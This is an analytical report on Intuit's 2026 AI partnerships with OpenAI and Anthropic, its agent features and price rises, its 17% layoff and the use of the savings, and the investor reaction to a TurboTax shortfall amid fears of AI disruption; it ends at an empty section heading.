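Intuit trains some of its own AI models and pays to use others. On 18 November 2025 it announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) valued the agreement at more than $100 million but did not say over what period. Reuters' *Intuit strikes $100 million deal to integrate OpenAI models into financial tools* (2025) treats that as the value of the whole deal, while Bramwell's *Intuit Reaches Multiyear Deal with OpenAI to Bring Its Roster of Apps* reports it as an annual payment.

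Reuters is more likely to be right. If Intuit were paying $100 million every year, the total would be several times higher, and OpenAI would have had good reason to announce the larger number. Spread over four years, $100 million is about 0.1% of Intuit's annual revenue, and even $100 million a year would be less than 0.5%.

For this money, Intuit gets OpenAI's most advanced models to help run some of its agents, including ones that forecast cash flow, prepare taxes and manage payroll. Its staff also kept using ChatGPT Enterprise. Under the partnership, Intuit's apps would appear inside ChatGPT, where people could estimate a refund, compare credit cards, connect with a tax expert or get suggestions for improving a business's cash flow. In Bramwell's example, a newly married couple who just bought a house type in their income and ask how big their refund will be, and the reply comes through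 TurboTax.

The agreement with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, followed on 24 February 2026. Intuit (2026) called it a multi-year partnership and gave no price. Most distinctively, it lets mid-sized businesses use Claude to build their own agents on Intuit's platform. For example, a restaurant group's agent could combine sales and stock data from other software with the food costs and payroll in Intuit's to identify which of the group's 15 locations are losing money. Aujla told Fortune about a winery whose agent monitors the weather and adjusts shipping so that the wine doesn't freeze. Intuit also gave its engineers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

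Intuit's products are also available inside Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. According to Intuit, refund estimates in Claude use the same core framework as TurboTax. Language models can make arithmetic mistakes and get tax rules wrong, so it is safer for Claude to pass the numbers to TurboTax than to calculate the refund itself. Credit Karma members can ask what is hurting their credit score, and QuickBooks customers can produce a profit and loss statement without opening QuickBooks.

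Intuit said that it uses customers' data inside Anthropic's products only with their permission, and that the data "stays protected within our systems and within these experiences". The words "within these experiences" imply that some data does leave Intuit's systems. For example, if Claude displays a profit and loss statement, the figures are in a conversation on Anthropic's service. When they announced the agreements, the companies didn't say how long OpenAI or Anthropic could keep such data, or whether they could train models on it. Customers would have to check each service's terms and their own account settings.

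### Selling through someone else's chat window

These agreements could bring Intuit customers it wouldn't otherwise reach, but they could also make those customers easier to lose. As people ask ChatGPT or Claude more about their money, they have less reason to open QuickBooks or TurboTax, and a chatbot could more easily send them to another company's software or answer without using any.

Intuit has a good reason to take the risk, because many people will ask chatbots about their taxes whether or not TurboTax is there, and a competitor could take its place. Constellation Research's *Intuit, OpenAI forge integration pact* put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million users when the deal was signed, compared with Intuit's 100 million customers. By August 2026, Intuit was relying on that audience to help repair its DIY tax business. Goodarzi said it would offer TurboTax through payroll companies and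 "leading LLM experiences", meaning chatbots built on large language models.

On the May call, he argued that chatbots would introduce customers to Intuit without replacing it. Constellation Research quotes him saying "you can't run your business with an LLM", because books, money and payroll have to be accurate and comply with the law. He expected some people to first find Intuit through an OpenAI or Anthropic model, then move to Intuit's platform once they had "a legitimate business".

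He is probably right about the records, at least for now. A chatbot can explain payroll, but someone still has to calculate the withholding, send the money, file the forms and keep a ledger that an auditor can follow. A business with ten years of accounts in QuickBooks won't move them without a strong reason. But his argument doesn't extend to the interface. Customers could keep their ledger in QuickBooks and do nearly all their work in Claude, which would make it harder for Intuit to show them offers for loans, payroll or expert help. In February 2026, Fortune similarly asked whether Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents, could eventually replace the software it was meant to power.

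Intuit's consumer products have less protection. Most people use TurboTax once a year and can start afresh with another program. Credit Karma mainly recommends financial products, which a chatbot with access to a person's accounts could plausibly do too. 24/7 Wall St. reported that in November 2026 Intuit cut its forecasts for Credit Karma and for its consumer business as a whole. Competition from chatbots could explain the cuts, but lenders' demand for new borrowers also affects Credit Karma's revenue, so the cuts alone aren't good evidence of that competition.

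### What arrived in August 2026

On the day of the layoff, Goodarzi promised "a sweeping expansion" of the platform in August. Agents would "complete critical workflows autonomously" instead of just pointing things out to customers. Accountants would be able to run their whole practice on the platform and get new clients through it. Intuit would raise prices at the top of its range and start charging for AI and human help based on use.

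The agents Intuit has released act mostly with the customer's permission. Customers can tell the Intuit Intelligence chat to create an invoice, connect a bank account or run payroll. Bramwell reports that for mid-sized businesses the chat acts only after the user confirms. "Invoicing on autopilot" drafts invoices from contracts and orders, then drafts reminders for unpaid ones, but the customer reviews the invoices and approves the reminders. Books Upkeep, however, can post transactions that nobody has looked at individually. Customers can also approve a recurring job once, such as a Monday report, and let the software repeat it.

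This is less than "autonomously" usually means, but the caution is sensible because a payroll mistake leaves employees with the wrong wages, which is worse than the few minutes lost to a bad report. The chat and the invoicing tool were also still in public beta testing, and only users with administrator rights could use the chat.

Accountants got more of what Goodarzi had promised them. Intuit Accountant Suite lets them look for problems across all their clients at once, set up a procedure and apply it to up to 50 clients in one batch, and see which tasks need approval. A tool for closing a client's books at month-end was open only to existing users who signed up for a test. The new partner program, which includes matching firms with clients, was due to start in early 2027.

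Intuit told accountants that the book-closing tool would let them "serve more clients without adding headcount". This pitches the tool as a replacement for workers, though at accounting firms rather than at Intuit. Intuit's executives usually describe the effect more gently. Anthony (2026), in *Advisory services reshape accounting education at Intuit*, reports that David Zasada, the company's vice president for education, said at its conference in October that AI was taking over repetitive tasks and "opening up a whole other class of jobs" in advising clients. AI could both replace some workers and create advisory jobs, but if each accountant can serve more clients, the profession needs many more clients, or much more advice for each one, to employ the same number of people.

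Intuit raised QuickBooks Online prices on schedule. *2026 pricing increase for QBO and QBO Payroll* (2026), from the QuickBooks reseller Fourlane, lists the new monthly prices. Essentials went from $75 to $85, Plus went from $115 to $140, and Advanced rose 24%, from $275 to $340. Prices for the cheapest plans stayed the same. Intuit's *QuickBooks Online August pricing changes and product updates* (2026) presented the increases as support for the new features.

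Whether Advanced became a worse deal depends on the customer. The price rose by $780 a year, but the plan now includes a bill-payment service that costs $540 a year separately. The net increase is therefore $240 for firms that were already buying the service, and the full $780 for firms that pay their bills another way and may not want the added features.

Intuit introduced a mild form of usage-based pricing, with a set allowance in eligible plans rather than a charge for every prompt. On its help pages for Ireland and Canada, Intuit says each eligible plan includes 25 chat prompts a month, roughly one per working day. Customers who use them all must buy more or wait until the next month. American customers also had a monthly limit that depended on their plan. Accountants got 200 or 1,000 questions during the test period, depending on their version of the suite.

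Limits help Intuit cover the cost of AI, which rises with each use, while ordinary software costs almost nothing extra to run. On a flat subscription, heavy users pay the same as customers who never use the AI. But Aujla told Fortune in February that the cost of agents was minimal. If that was still true in August, the limits were probably as much a way to earn more from heavy users as a way to cover costs. They also make it harder for Intuit to get customers into the habit of using its AI, since those who run out of prompts can ask ChatGPT instead.

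By November the launch had not produced an obvious jump in sales. Excluding Mailchimp, Intuit's business division grew 15% in the quarter from August to October, the same rate as in the previous quarter. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the growth in online products to higher prices, customers choosing more expensive products, and more customers. Because Intuit raised prices in the same quarter as the launch, the revenue figures can't show how much customers valued the new AI.

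### How accurate the AI is

Intuit has published little about how often its AI is right. Its clearest claim is about language models that it trained on financial data, which run agents in QuickBooks and Enterprise Suite. Intuit said that early results showed 5% better accuracy and half the delay on "some accounting workflows", compared with "certain" general-purpose models. Intuit ran these tests itself, on tasks it selected. A 5% improvement could mean a rise from 80% to 84%, which would leave a bookkeeper with many errors to correct, or from 94% to almost 99%, which would leave very few.

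If Intuit's accounting agent were right 98% of the time, 50 million recommendations a week would include a million wrong ones. Most would do no harm if someone caught them, so human review matters a lot. But Books Upkeep sends people only the transactions on which the AI has low confidence, which works well if the AI usually has low confidence when it is wrong. A transaction that it misfiles with high confidence goes straight into the books and stays there until an Intuit expert finds it in a regular check or the customer's accountant notices it.

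People can also be poor checkers. An accountant who has approved hundreds of correct suggestions in a row is likely to pay less attention to the next one. Intuit's colored signals may direct attention to the doubtful cases, or they may encourage people to approve the others without checking them.

Some users were unhappy with QuickBooks Online's basic features. In *Pricing and downgrading subscriptions*, a thread on Intuit's feedback board, one user wrote that many accounting professionals would gladly go back to the version of a few years ago, and complained of time lost to "broken functionality". Such threads attract dissatisfied users, so this one doesn't show how common the problem was. But Intuit seems to have heard the complaint often enough to act, since its August release prominently featured faster loading, more reliable bank feeds and fewer duplicate entries alongside the new AI.

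## Where the savings went

Much of the coverage implied that the layoff would help pay for building and running these AI products. Reuters' *Intuit boosts annual forecasts, to cut 17% of global staff* (2026) paired the job cuts with a sharper focus on AI-powered financial software. Bloomberg Law's *Intuit Suffers Worst Plunge Since 2003 After Announcing Job Cuts* said the cuts would trim costs while Intuit invested in AI products. Neither article quite said that Intuit was reallocating money from salaries to AI, and Goodarzi and Aujla told analysts something else.

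On the May earnings call, Zelnick asked how much of the restructuring reflected "a structural shift from labor to tokens", and how Intuit would reinvest the savings. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a small unit of text. Goodarzi didn't mention tokens, according to Insider Monkey's transcript. He said "a big chunk" of the savings would go to profit margins and earnings per share, and "a smaller part" to the fastest-growing businesses: assisted tax, handling customers' money and mid-sized businesses. He thought Intuit's own productivity gains were already funding those businesses quite well. Aujla added that most of the cost reductions would reach "the bottom line".

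Even the smaller part wouldn't necessarily go to AI. Assisted tax employs human experts, and Intuit was hiring salespeople to win mid-sized businesses.

Goodarzi also mentioned winning back DIY taxpayers who earn under $50,000 when he explained where the money was going. Minutes later he told Zukin not to connect the job cuts to DIY tax. Both statements can be true if he meant only that the weak tax results hadn't caused the cuts. Intuit planned to win these taxpayers back mainly by charging less, so some of the savings may in effect go to customers. The accounts would show that only as lower revenue.

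Executives have good reason to promise profits on an earnings call, and Goodarzi had reason to stress the Big Bets when he wrote to staff. Intuit's accounts are a better guide to where the savings went, but using them requires an estimate of how much the company saved.

### The cost of the layoff and the annual savings

In May Intuit expected the layoff to cost $300 million to $340 million, or $100,000 to $113,000 for each of 3,000 jobs. Most of this would be cash for severance and benefits, according to the 8-K text on the investor site Boardroom Alpha (2026). In August Intuit reported an actual charge of $293 million, or about $95,000 for each of roughly 3,100 jobs.

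Intuit did not announce a figure for the annual savings. If each job cost between $150,000 and $250,000 a year in salary, bonus, benefits and payroll taxes, cutting 3,100 jobs would save $465 million to $775 million in cash a year, enough to recover the charge in five to eight months. The cost per job is an assumption, but the severance bill partly supports it. In the 2024 layoff, Intuit gave departing American employees at least 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service, so someone with five years at the company got at least half a year's pay. If people in 2026 received about as much, $95,000 in severance implies an annual cost of roughly $190,000 per job.

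Intuit also saves on stock compensation, which cost it $2.06 billion in fiscal 2026, or about $112,000 per employee, although large awards to executives raise the average. At $50,000 to $110,000 per eliminated job, the layoff saves another $155 million to $340 million a year.

The total is then about $620 million to $1.1 billion a year, or 3% to 5% of fiscal 2026 revenue. It will be lower if Intuit refills some of the jobs.

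### Buybacks and research spending

Intuit spends far more than this on buying back its own shares. A buyback leaves fewer shares outstanding, so each remaining share gets a larger part of the profit. Intuit bought back $1.6 billion of stock between February and April 2026, about 1.5 to 2.5 times the estimated annual savings. It bought back another $2.1 billion the following quarter. Buybacks for fiscal 2026 totaled $5.5 billion, about $2.7 billion more than the year before.

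The layoff didn't pay for those purchases. Most of the departing American employees were on the payroll until 31 July, the last day of the fiscal year, so the savings had barely begun. But the buybacks do show that Intuit wasn't short of money for AI. It could have spent another $500 million on AI, kept every employee, and still bought back far more stock than in fiscal 2025. (It borrowed $1.75 billion in June, but said the money would help it deal with debt due in fiscal 2027.)

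Shareholders are likely to receive much of the later money too. In August Intuit raised its quarterly dividend from $1.20 to $1.38 a share, which will cost about $200 million more a year, roughly a fifth to a third of the estimated savings. Aujla said he expected buybacks to remain a large use of cash. 24/7 Wall St. reported in November that Intuit would also spend the cash from selling Mailchimp, about $3.3 billion before taxes, on buybacks within fiscal 2027. Intuit could have used that cash for AI if it had needed to.

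Intuit's research and development spending, which includes much of the work on AI products, rose 18% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. In the last quarter, after Intuit announced the layoff, it rose only 7%, to $857 million. For the full year, it rose $448 million, to $3.4 billion.

The slowdown suggests that Intuit did not sharply increase its AI spending, but one quarter is weak evidence. Restructuring costs may also include some pay for employees who had already stopped working, which would make research spending look lower. The full-year increase is more informative. Intuit spent $448 million more on research in the same year that it almost doubled its buybacks, before the layoff had produced significant savings.

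### The 2024 layoff

Intuit's previous layoff is a better example of reallocation, at least as Goodarzi presented it. In July 2024 he told staff that about 1,800 people, 10% of the workforce, would leave. "We do not do layoffs to cut costs," he wrote in the email, quoted in *Intuit is laying off 1,800 employees* (Estrada, 2024). Intuit planned to invest more in generative AI, including Intuit Assist, and in other priorities such as mid-sized businesses and international growth. It also planned to hire about 1,800 new people, mainly in engineering, product and customer-facing jobs, and expected its headcount to grow in fiscal 2025.

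AI explains less of that layoff than the email suggests. Intuit had judged that 1,050 of the 1,800 were not meeting expectations. It could replace a weak engineer with one who knew machine learning, but it could have replaced that engineer anyway. Intuit eliminated more than 300 other jobs to streamline work and move resources to growth areas, which is closer to reallocation. It also cut the number of executives by about 10%, moved 80 technology jobs to sites where it was expanding, and closed its offices in Edmonton and Boise. The two offices had more than 250 employees, some of whom could move to other Intuit sites.

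Intuit seems to have done the hiring, since its headcount was about 18,200 in July 2025, according to Reuters, the same as in July 2023. But it may have hired some of those people before the layoff, and the totals don't show whether the new employees worked on AI.

Aujla told Zelnick that the 2026 layoff differed from the 2024 one because most of the savings would go to profit. Intuit also explained the two layoffs differently. In 2024 it connected the layoff with AI and denied that it was cutting costs, while in 2026 it denied the connection with AI and promised investors lower costs. Fortune nevertheless likened the two, describing the 2024 layoff as "also framed around an AI reset".

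Goodarzi had been willing to give AI as a reason two years earlier, which makes the 2026 denial a little more believable. He may have become warier of saying so since then, but the promise about profit was specific enough for investors to check.

### Profit after the cuts

Intuit forecasts non-GAAP operating income of about $8.1 billion for fiscal 2027, up 17% to 18% from $6.9 billion in fiscal 2026. Both figures use the new definition, which counts pay in shares as a cost. The fiscal 2026 figure under the old definition was $8.9 billion, which is not comparable with the forecast.

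In Intuit's August remarks, Aujla defended the change by saying that pay in shares is a recurring part of what employees earn. The change also means that non-GAAP profit includes more of the savings from a layoff. Under the old definition it included only the cash savings, but now it includes the savings in shares too.

The table uses the new definition throughout. For the earlier periods, it subtracts pay in shares from the non-GAAP profit Intuit originally reported. The forecast is the midpoint of the range Intuit gave in August.

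| Period | Revenue ($ billions) | Operating profit ($ billions) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 18.83 | 5.60 | 29.8% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 21.45 | 6.88 | 32.1% |
| Fiscal 2027, forecast | 23.40 | 8.10 | 34.6% |
| August to October 2025 | 3.89 | 0.72 | 18.4% |
| August to October 2026 | 4.35 | 1.05 | 24.0% |

Intuit forecasts a margin 2.6 percentage points higher in fiscal 2027, worth about $600 million in profit. Aujla said the increase would come from the workforce savings and continued efficiency gains, and that spending on sales, marketing and product innovation would offset part of it. This matches what he and Goodarzi had told analysts in May.

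Intuit's margin had already risen 2.3 points in fiscal 2026, almost entirely without the layoff, so the savings don't add much to the usual pace of improvement. They may instead sustain that pace. Intuit expected revenue growth to slow from 14% to between 9% and 10%, partly because it was cutting TurboTax prices, and slower growth normally makes it harder to raise margins.

The savings are clearer in total costs. Excluding the restructuring charge, Intuit's GAAP costs rose 10% in fiscal 2026, while its August forecast implied a rise of only about 4% in fiscal 2027. Another 10% rise would have put fiscal 2027 costs about $840 million above the level the forecast implied. That difference is near the middle of the estimated savings of $620 million to $1.1 billion, though slower sales would have held down some costs anyway.

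In the first quarter after most of the departures, Intuit's GAAP operating income rose to $868 million from $534 million a year earlier, according to *Intuit zvýšil štvrťročné tržby o 12 % a dohodol predaj Mailchimpu* (2026) from SmartArena, a Slovak business site. Intuit had forecast at most $729 million. Revenue rose 12%, while costs rose 4%.

The layoff accounts for at most part of the improvement. On the new non-GAAP basis, operating profit rose by about $331 million from the same quarter of 2025. It had risen by $273 million a year earlier, when Intuit had no comparable savings.

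Intuit's revised forecast may be better evidence of where the savings went. In November it lowered its revenue forecast for the year by about $170 million, because of Credit Karma, but left its profit forecast unchanged, so it now expects to spend about $170 million less than it planned in August. Some costs, such as advertising, fall when a business expects fewer sales, but a company determined to spend its payroll savings on AI could have accepted a lower profit instead of cutting spending by the full amount.

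### Whether any of the money paid for AI

The best argument for reallocation starts from Intuit's promises to shareholders. Aujla committed the company to raising its overall margin even as it sells more services that include AI and human experts. He also promised that non-GAAP earnings per share would grow by at least the high teens each year. (In May he had said at least the mid-teens, but he attributed the increase to the new treatment of pay in shares.) Such promises can leave a company little room for new costs, even if it has billions in cash. Extra spending on AI lowers the margin unless the company offsets it elsewhere, and cutting 3,000 salaries saves a lot of money.

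The layoff may have made room for AI spending, though Intuit could easily have afforded that spending without it. This argument is plausible, but it applies equally to advertising, lower prices for tax preparation or pay for tax experts. If it is right, AI was one of several things the layoff helped pay for.

Intuit has said more about its spending on customers. Estrada (2026), in *Intuit hits a record milestone of $20 billion in revenue*, writes that the company's priority for fiscal 2027 is to rebuild customer acquisition, even if revenue grows more slowly. Goodarzi said he was "personally dissatisfied" with DIY tax and with the cheaper end of the business division. Of the areas where Aujla said Intuit would spend more, product innovation is the most likely to include a lot of AI, but he didn't say how much would go to it.

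Intuit's August forecast leaves plenty of room for new AI spending. Its costs would rise by about $675 million in fiscal 2027 even after the job cuts. If the cuts save $620 million to $1.1 billion, other costs must rise by a total of $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion. AI spending almost certainly accounts for some of that increase. But Intuit also expected about $1.9 billion in additional revenue, enough to cover the whole increase without the savings from the layoff.

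Intuit does not report its AI spending separately. Research and development spending covers engineers who build AI agents as well as those who repair bank feeds. The cost of running AI models for customers probably falls under cost of service revenue, along with tax experts' wages. Cost of service revenue rose 11% in fiscal 2026 while service revenue rose 15%, so AI had not made Intuit's services visibly more expensive to provide. Spending on AI tools for Intuit's own staff could appear under almost any heading.

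Of Intuit's two big AI partnerships, only the OpenAI agreement has a public price, a little over $100 million over several years. That is about two or three months of the estimated cash savings, or what Intuit spent on buybacks in about a week at its May to July pace.

The evidence on hiring is no clearer. In the 8-K, Intuit linked possible office closures to growing its technology teams elsewhere, which suggests some reallocation, but it did not say how many jobs were involved. It had slightly fewer vacancies in June than a year earlier, and the only expansion Goodarzi gave a figure for on the May call was in sales. Intuit could settle much of the question by publishing what it spends on AI models and computing, and how many of its new employees work on AI.

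## How investors reacted

On the evening of 20 May, Goodarzi and Aujla told analysts that most of the savings from the layoff would go to profit. Shareholders usually like such promises, but Intuit's shares fell 20% the next day, their largest one-day drop since March 2003. Several headlines linked the drop to the job cuts. However, investors learned of the layoff most of a trading day before they saw the company's results, so their reactions to the two can be roughly separated.

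### 20 and 21 May by the clock

Reuters published the story by Singh and Singh on 20 May, before the results. Intuit's shares were down nearly 5% in morning trading but recovered slightly by the close. Intuit published its results just after the market closed and had scheduled a call with analysts for 4:30 p.m. Eastern time. Rooprai and Babu (2026), in *Intuit misses quarterly revenue estimates, announces plans to cut 17% of workforce*, reported that the shares fell 10% in after-hours trading. The fall had doubled by the end of the next day, when the shares closed at $307.07, according to Bloomberg Law.

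| Time (US Eastern) | What investors learned | Intuit's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May, morning | Reuters reports the layoff | Down nearly 5% |
| 20 May, 4 p.m. | Market closes | $383.93, down about 4% |
| 20 May, evening | Results, a lower TurboTax forecast, the cost of the layoff | Down 10% after hours |
| 21 May, 4 p.m. | Market closes | $307.07, down 20% |

Intuit had about 277 million shares, so the first day's fall took a little over $4 billion off its market value and the second day's took about $21 billion. Roughly five-sixths of the two-day loss came after the results. (Some coverage confused the two days. AllInvestView's *Intuit Inc. Q3 2026 Earnings Recap* (2026) attributes a 3.9% fall to the results, but that matches the session before Intuit published them.)

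The layoff may not explain even the 4% fall on 20 May. Investors often sell before results they are nervous about. Estrada reported that Intuit's shares fell 3.37% in the hours before its next results on 25 August, with no layoff in the news. Software shares also tend to move together, so a broad fall in the sector could have produced much of the drop on 20 May. By midday on 2 June, the day a critical report on Intuit came out, ServiceNow was down 7% and Workday 6%, according to *Software stocks under pressure* (2026), a market update from Briefing.com.

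The 20% drop doesn't reflect only the reaction to the results either, because Intuit also gave the cost of the layoff and its plans for the savings that evening. The results may also have changed how investors saw the layoff. At noon, a 17% cut at a company with rising profits could look like routine reorganization. Once Intuit reported a shortfall at TurboTax that evening, an investor could reasonably take the cut as a sign that management expected worse. The timing of the price changes can't show how much of the drop came from that suspicion and how much from disappointment about the tax business.

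Considered only as a cost cut, the layoff should have raised Intuit's share price. Goldman Sachs estimated on 2 June that the layoff would save $976 million a year, of which Intuit would reinvest about a quarter. The rest is worth about $550 million a year after tax. Investors were then paying 19 times earnings for the shares, so that amount would add roughly $10 billion to Intuit's value, if the savings last and investors had not already counted on them.

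Most analysts who explained the fall in Intuit's shares blamed its tax business. Siti Panigrahi of Mizuho attributed the fall to the TurboTax shortfall, according to Stocktwits' *Why Did INTU, BJ, AZO Stocks Tumble To 52-Week Lows?*. Briefing.com's *Intuit Under Pressure as Softer Tax Season Overshadows EPS Beat* (2026) also called the soft tax season the likely main cause. MarketBeat's *Intuit (NASDAQ:INTU) Reaches New 12-Month Low Following Analyst Downgrade* said investors disliked the layoff and feared it would disrupt the business, but MarketBeat generated the article automatically and named no investor who thought so.

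### The TurboTax shortfall

Intuit cut its forecast for TurboTax revenue in fiscal 2026 only slightly. *Intuit slumps to more than five-year low on slashed TurboTax outlook* (2026), an Investing.com report, gives the old range as $5.305 billion to $5.330 billion and the new one as $5.277 billion to $5.282 billion, a drop of $38 million, or 0.7%, at the midpoint. Almost everything else was better than expected, including profit for the quarter and the forecast for the next one. Total revenue of $8.56 billion was slightly below or slightly above analysts' average estimate, depending on which published average is used.

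A $38 million shortfall is too small to explain a $21 billion drop in Intuit's value by itself, so investors were presumably worried about what it implied for later years.

In TickerTrends' *INTU Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Goodarzi told Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley how TurboTax had lost the most price-sensitive DIY filers, those earning less than $50,000 a year. TurboTax charged according to how complicated a return was. Someone whose only income was a wage might file for free, but the same person might have to pay after donating to charity. For three or four years Intuit had attracted these filers with one-time offers. It found that they wanted to come back the next year and get the same product at the same price. Many were not looking for free software, since they were paying Intuit's competitors.

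A smaller market explains part of the loss. Intuit expected the number of Americans filing returns to fall by 0.3%, leaving about 2 million fewer returns than forecasters had predicted. But Webull's *Intuit Stock Cracks After Layoffs, TurboTax Warning* reported that Intuit expected TurboTax's online returns to fall by about 2%, so TurboTax was also losing share.

Intuit's assisted tax business was still growing fast, but it mildly disappointed some investors. Intuit expected TurboTax Live revenue to grow 36%, down from 47% the year before, and promotions had lowered the average price by 1%. Weiss wrote that TurboTax Live had not given the shares the boost Morgan Stanley had expected.

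Intuit's figures imply that DIY revenue fell much more than the small change in the forecast suggests. If TurboTax Live made up 53% of TurboTax revenue in fiscal 2026 and 42% the year before, the rest of TurboTax's revenue fell from about $2.9 billion to about $2.5 billion, or around 13%. Most of this was probably good for Intuit, since many DIY customers had moved to the more expensive service. But Intuit didn't say how much of the fall came from those customers and how much came from customers who left. Goodarzi expected TurboTax to keep its share of DIY revenue. Unless he was counting it differently, that means the whole DIY market was shrinking at about the same rate.

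### Downgrades and the case for staying

Analysts at banks and brokerages publish a rating, such as buy, hold or sell, and a price target, their estimate of a share's price in about a year. After the results, most cut their targets and kept their ratings. The changes in the table come from Stocktwits, Rautmare's *INTU Hit By Wave Of Price Target Cuts After ‘Expectation Mismatch’* (2026), and MarketBeat reports, including *Intuit (NASDAQ:INTU) Downgraded by Freedom Capital to Hold* (2026). "Positive" covers buy, outperform and overweight, which mean nearly the same thing.

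| Firm | Rating | Old target | New target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | Positive | $897 | $707 | -21% |
| Mizuho | Positive | $600 | $500 | -17% |
| KeyBanc | Positive | $520 | $450 | -13% |
| Barclays | Positive | $540 | $443 | -18% |
| BMO Capital | Positive | $550 | $412 | -25% |
| Oppenheimer | Positive | $558 | $406 | -27% |
| Stifel | Positive | $500 | $375 | -25% |
| Wells Fargo | Neutral | $425 | $360 | -15% |

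Every new price target was still well above $307. Unlike most other firms, Freedom Capital lowered its rating, from strong buy to hold.

Raimo Lenschow of Barclays thought the problem was partly trust. Intuit's managers had sounded very confident before the results, which created what Barclays called an "expectations mismatch". Wells Fargo put Intuit in the "can't disprove AI disruption penalty box for now". Investors had trouble ruling out AI disruption because losing low-income filers is what they would expect to see first if AI were about to take over tax preparation, but also what they would expect if a competitor were simply cheaper. Kirk Materne of Evercore ISI told Bloomberg that weak TurboTax sales had reopened the debate over whether AI was hurting Intuit.

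Optimists pointed mostly to assisted tax and the low share price. Weiss called the price "very undemanding" for a company whose earnings he expected to keep growing by 15% or more a year. According to the Miami Herald, Morgan Stanley also argued that TurboTax still has advantages a new competitor lacks, such as customers' trust, their returns from previous years, and the ability to import tax forms. Alex Markgraff of KeyBanc liked the reorganization itself.

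The numbers on assisted tax support them. Goldman estimates that an assisted customer brings in about $224 a year and a DIY customer about $86, so each customer who moves from DIY to assisted offsets the loss of about 1.6 DIY customers. TurboTax also prepares only about a tenth of all assisted returns in the United States, so it has plenty of room to grow.

Five days after the results, Barchart's *Do Wall Street Analysts Like Intuit Stock* (2026) counted 25 buy ratings and six holds among 31 analysts. These ratings offer limited reassurance because analysts rarely recommend selling and often change their ratings only after the price has moved. MarketBeat noted that Vasant Prabhu, a company director, bought shares after the fall.

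Intuit's shares fell again on 26 May, closing down nearly 5%, then recovered to $353.76 by 1 June. The next morning Goldman downgraded the stock to sell with a price target of $276, and by midday the shares had fallen 9%.

### Did filers leave for AI or for cheaper software?

Goodarzi said the layoff was unrelated to AI, and on the same call he told Weiss the same about the lost DIY customers: "none of this has anything to do with AI". He said they had left because they would accept a much worse product if the price was right.

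Although Goldman recommended selling the shares, it mostly agreed with him about the 2026 tax season. Its industry contacts didn't think AI competitors were taking customers from TurboTax yet. They said price-sensitive filers were increasingly willing to try FreeTaxUSA, a low-cost tax website, and the tax services of consumer finance companies. Goldman also found that Google searches for "free taxes" and similar phrases had grown faster than searches for "TurboTax" since 2018, a shift that began too early for recent AI to be its main cause.

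But Goldman's own figures suggest that AI played some part. Its contacts estimated that people filed 500,000 to 1 million returns with new AI tools in 2026. TurboTax handled about 43 million returns the year before, so a 2% decline is about 860,000 returns. TurboTax has roughly 44% of the do-it-yourself market. If the AI tools drew evenly from all do-it-yourself filers, they took 220,000 to 440,000 returns from TurboTax, or about a quarter to a half of its decline.

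This estimate is rough. The real share could be lower, because some people who used the new tools may have been first-time filers or previously paid an accountant. It could also be higher if the tools appealed especially to people annoyed by TurboTax's prices. But "none" is hard to believe unless the contacts' estimate is badly wrong.

AI can also lead to price competition. The financial app Chime offers customers free tax filing through software from a company called April, which Goldman describes as AI-powered. A TurboTax customer who switched to Chime to save $80 left because of price but ended up with an AI product. If AI lets new companies build decent tax software cheaply, TurboTax will first experience this as price competition, and the customers who leave may not know or care how the cheaper product works. Goodarzi could therefore be right about why customers leave and still underestimate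 the role of AI.

Intuit could help settle the question by surveying former customers about what they switched to. On the call, Goodarzi gave no breakdown of the competitors they went to.

### Why Goldman expected worse

Goldman based its case for selling on the next few tax seasons. It argued that tax is more exposed to AI than bookkeeping because each return is a separate job with a clear end, so filers can easily switch software between returns.

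Goldman also calculated the cost of using an AI model to prepare a moderately complicated return, for someone with a job, two bank accounts, a brokerage account, a small business and some charitable deductions. The documents and the finished form come to about 14,000 tokens. Checking and correcting the work raises the total to about 37,000. At $2.50 per million tokens for reading and $10 per million for writing, the return costs 12 cents.

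TurboTax's DIY software is already cheap to run, so a startup's ability to prepare returns for 12 cents is less alarming than it looks. Goldman estimates that the software costs TurboTax about $11 a return, while persuading people to use it costs around $250 for each customer won or retained. A startup also needs to find customers, earn their trust and make money from them, and Goldman was less sure how free tools would make money. One of the most promising, Prime Meridian, had to stop accepting new users several times during the 2026 season.

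The comparison is more worrying for assisted tax, where human experts raise the cost to about $51 a return. If people come to trust software with complicated returns, Intuit could lose the business that was making up for its DIY losses. Goodarzi told Materne that better software wouldn't change what these customers want.

Goldman's central scenario put TurboTax revenue in 2030 at 18% below its fiscal 2025 level, and its other scenarios ranged from a 90% fall to a 74% rise. For fiscal 2027, Goldman expected Intuit's total revenue to grow 8%, compared with the average analyst forecast of 12%, and TurboTax revenue to grow just 2%.

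### Whether fear of AI led to the job cuts

Investors had clearly feared AI since well before the layoff. Rooprai and Babu described possible AI disruption of Intuit's tax business as a key investor concern that was weighing on its shares. But competitive pressure explains the layoff only if Intuit's managers cut jobs because of that pressure.

On Intuit's May call, an analyst named Panigrahi said investors were concerned about AI disrupting software, and asked how Goodarzi could give them confidence in the company's growth and profit margins. In his answer, Goodarzi talked about Intuit's fast-growing businesses and its plan for DIY tax. He also said the company was focused on running efficiently, which was partly why it had cut 17% of its workforce, and promised that earnings per share would grow by more than 15% a year.

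This doesn't prove that the fear caused the layoff. Panigrahi had asked about margins as well as AI, and any chief executive who had just announced a large cost cut would mention it. Goodarzi told Zukin that Intuit had acted from strength, "replacing the roof while the sun is shining". Intuit's profits fit that description, but its shares had lost about 40% of their value that year. Managers in that position usually feel pressure to promise higher profits, and they have a personal stake in the share price because their pay includes shares.

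The evidence is weaker that AI competitors' success with customers led to the cuts. Those competitors handled at most a million tax returns, QuickBooks was growing, and Goodarzi said the layoff decision was separate from the DIY results. Intuit could still have made the cuts to prepare for competition from AI. Goodarzi told analysts he wanted Intuit to move faster than entrepreneurs, and Goldman saw the layoff as a first step towards developing AI products more quickly. But companies wanted to move fast before AI too, and could give that reason for almost any reorganization.

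### The August forecast

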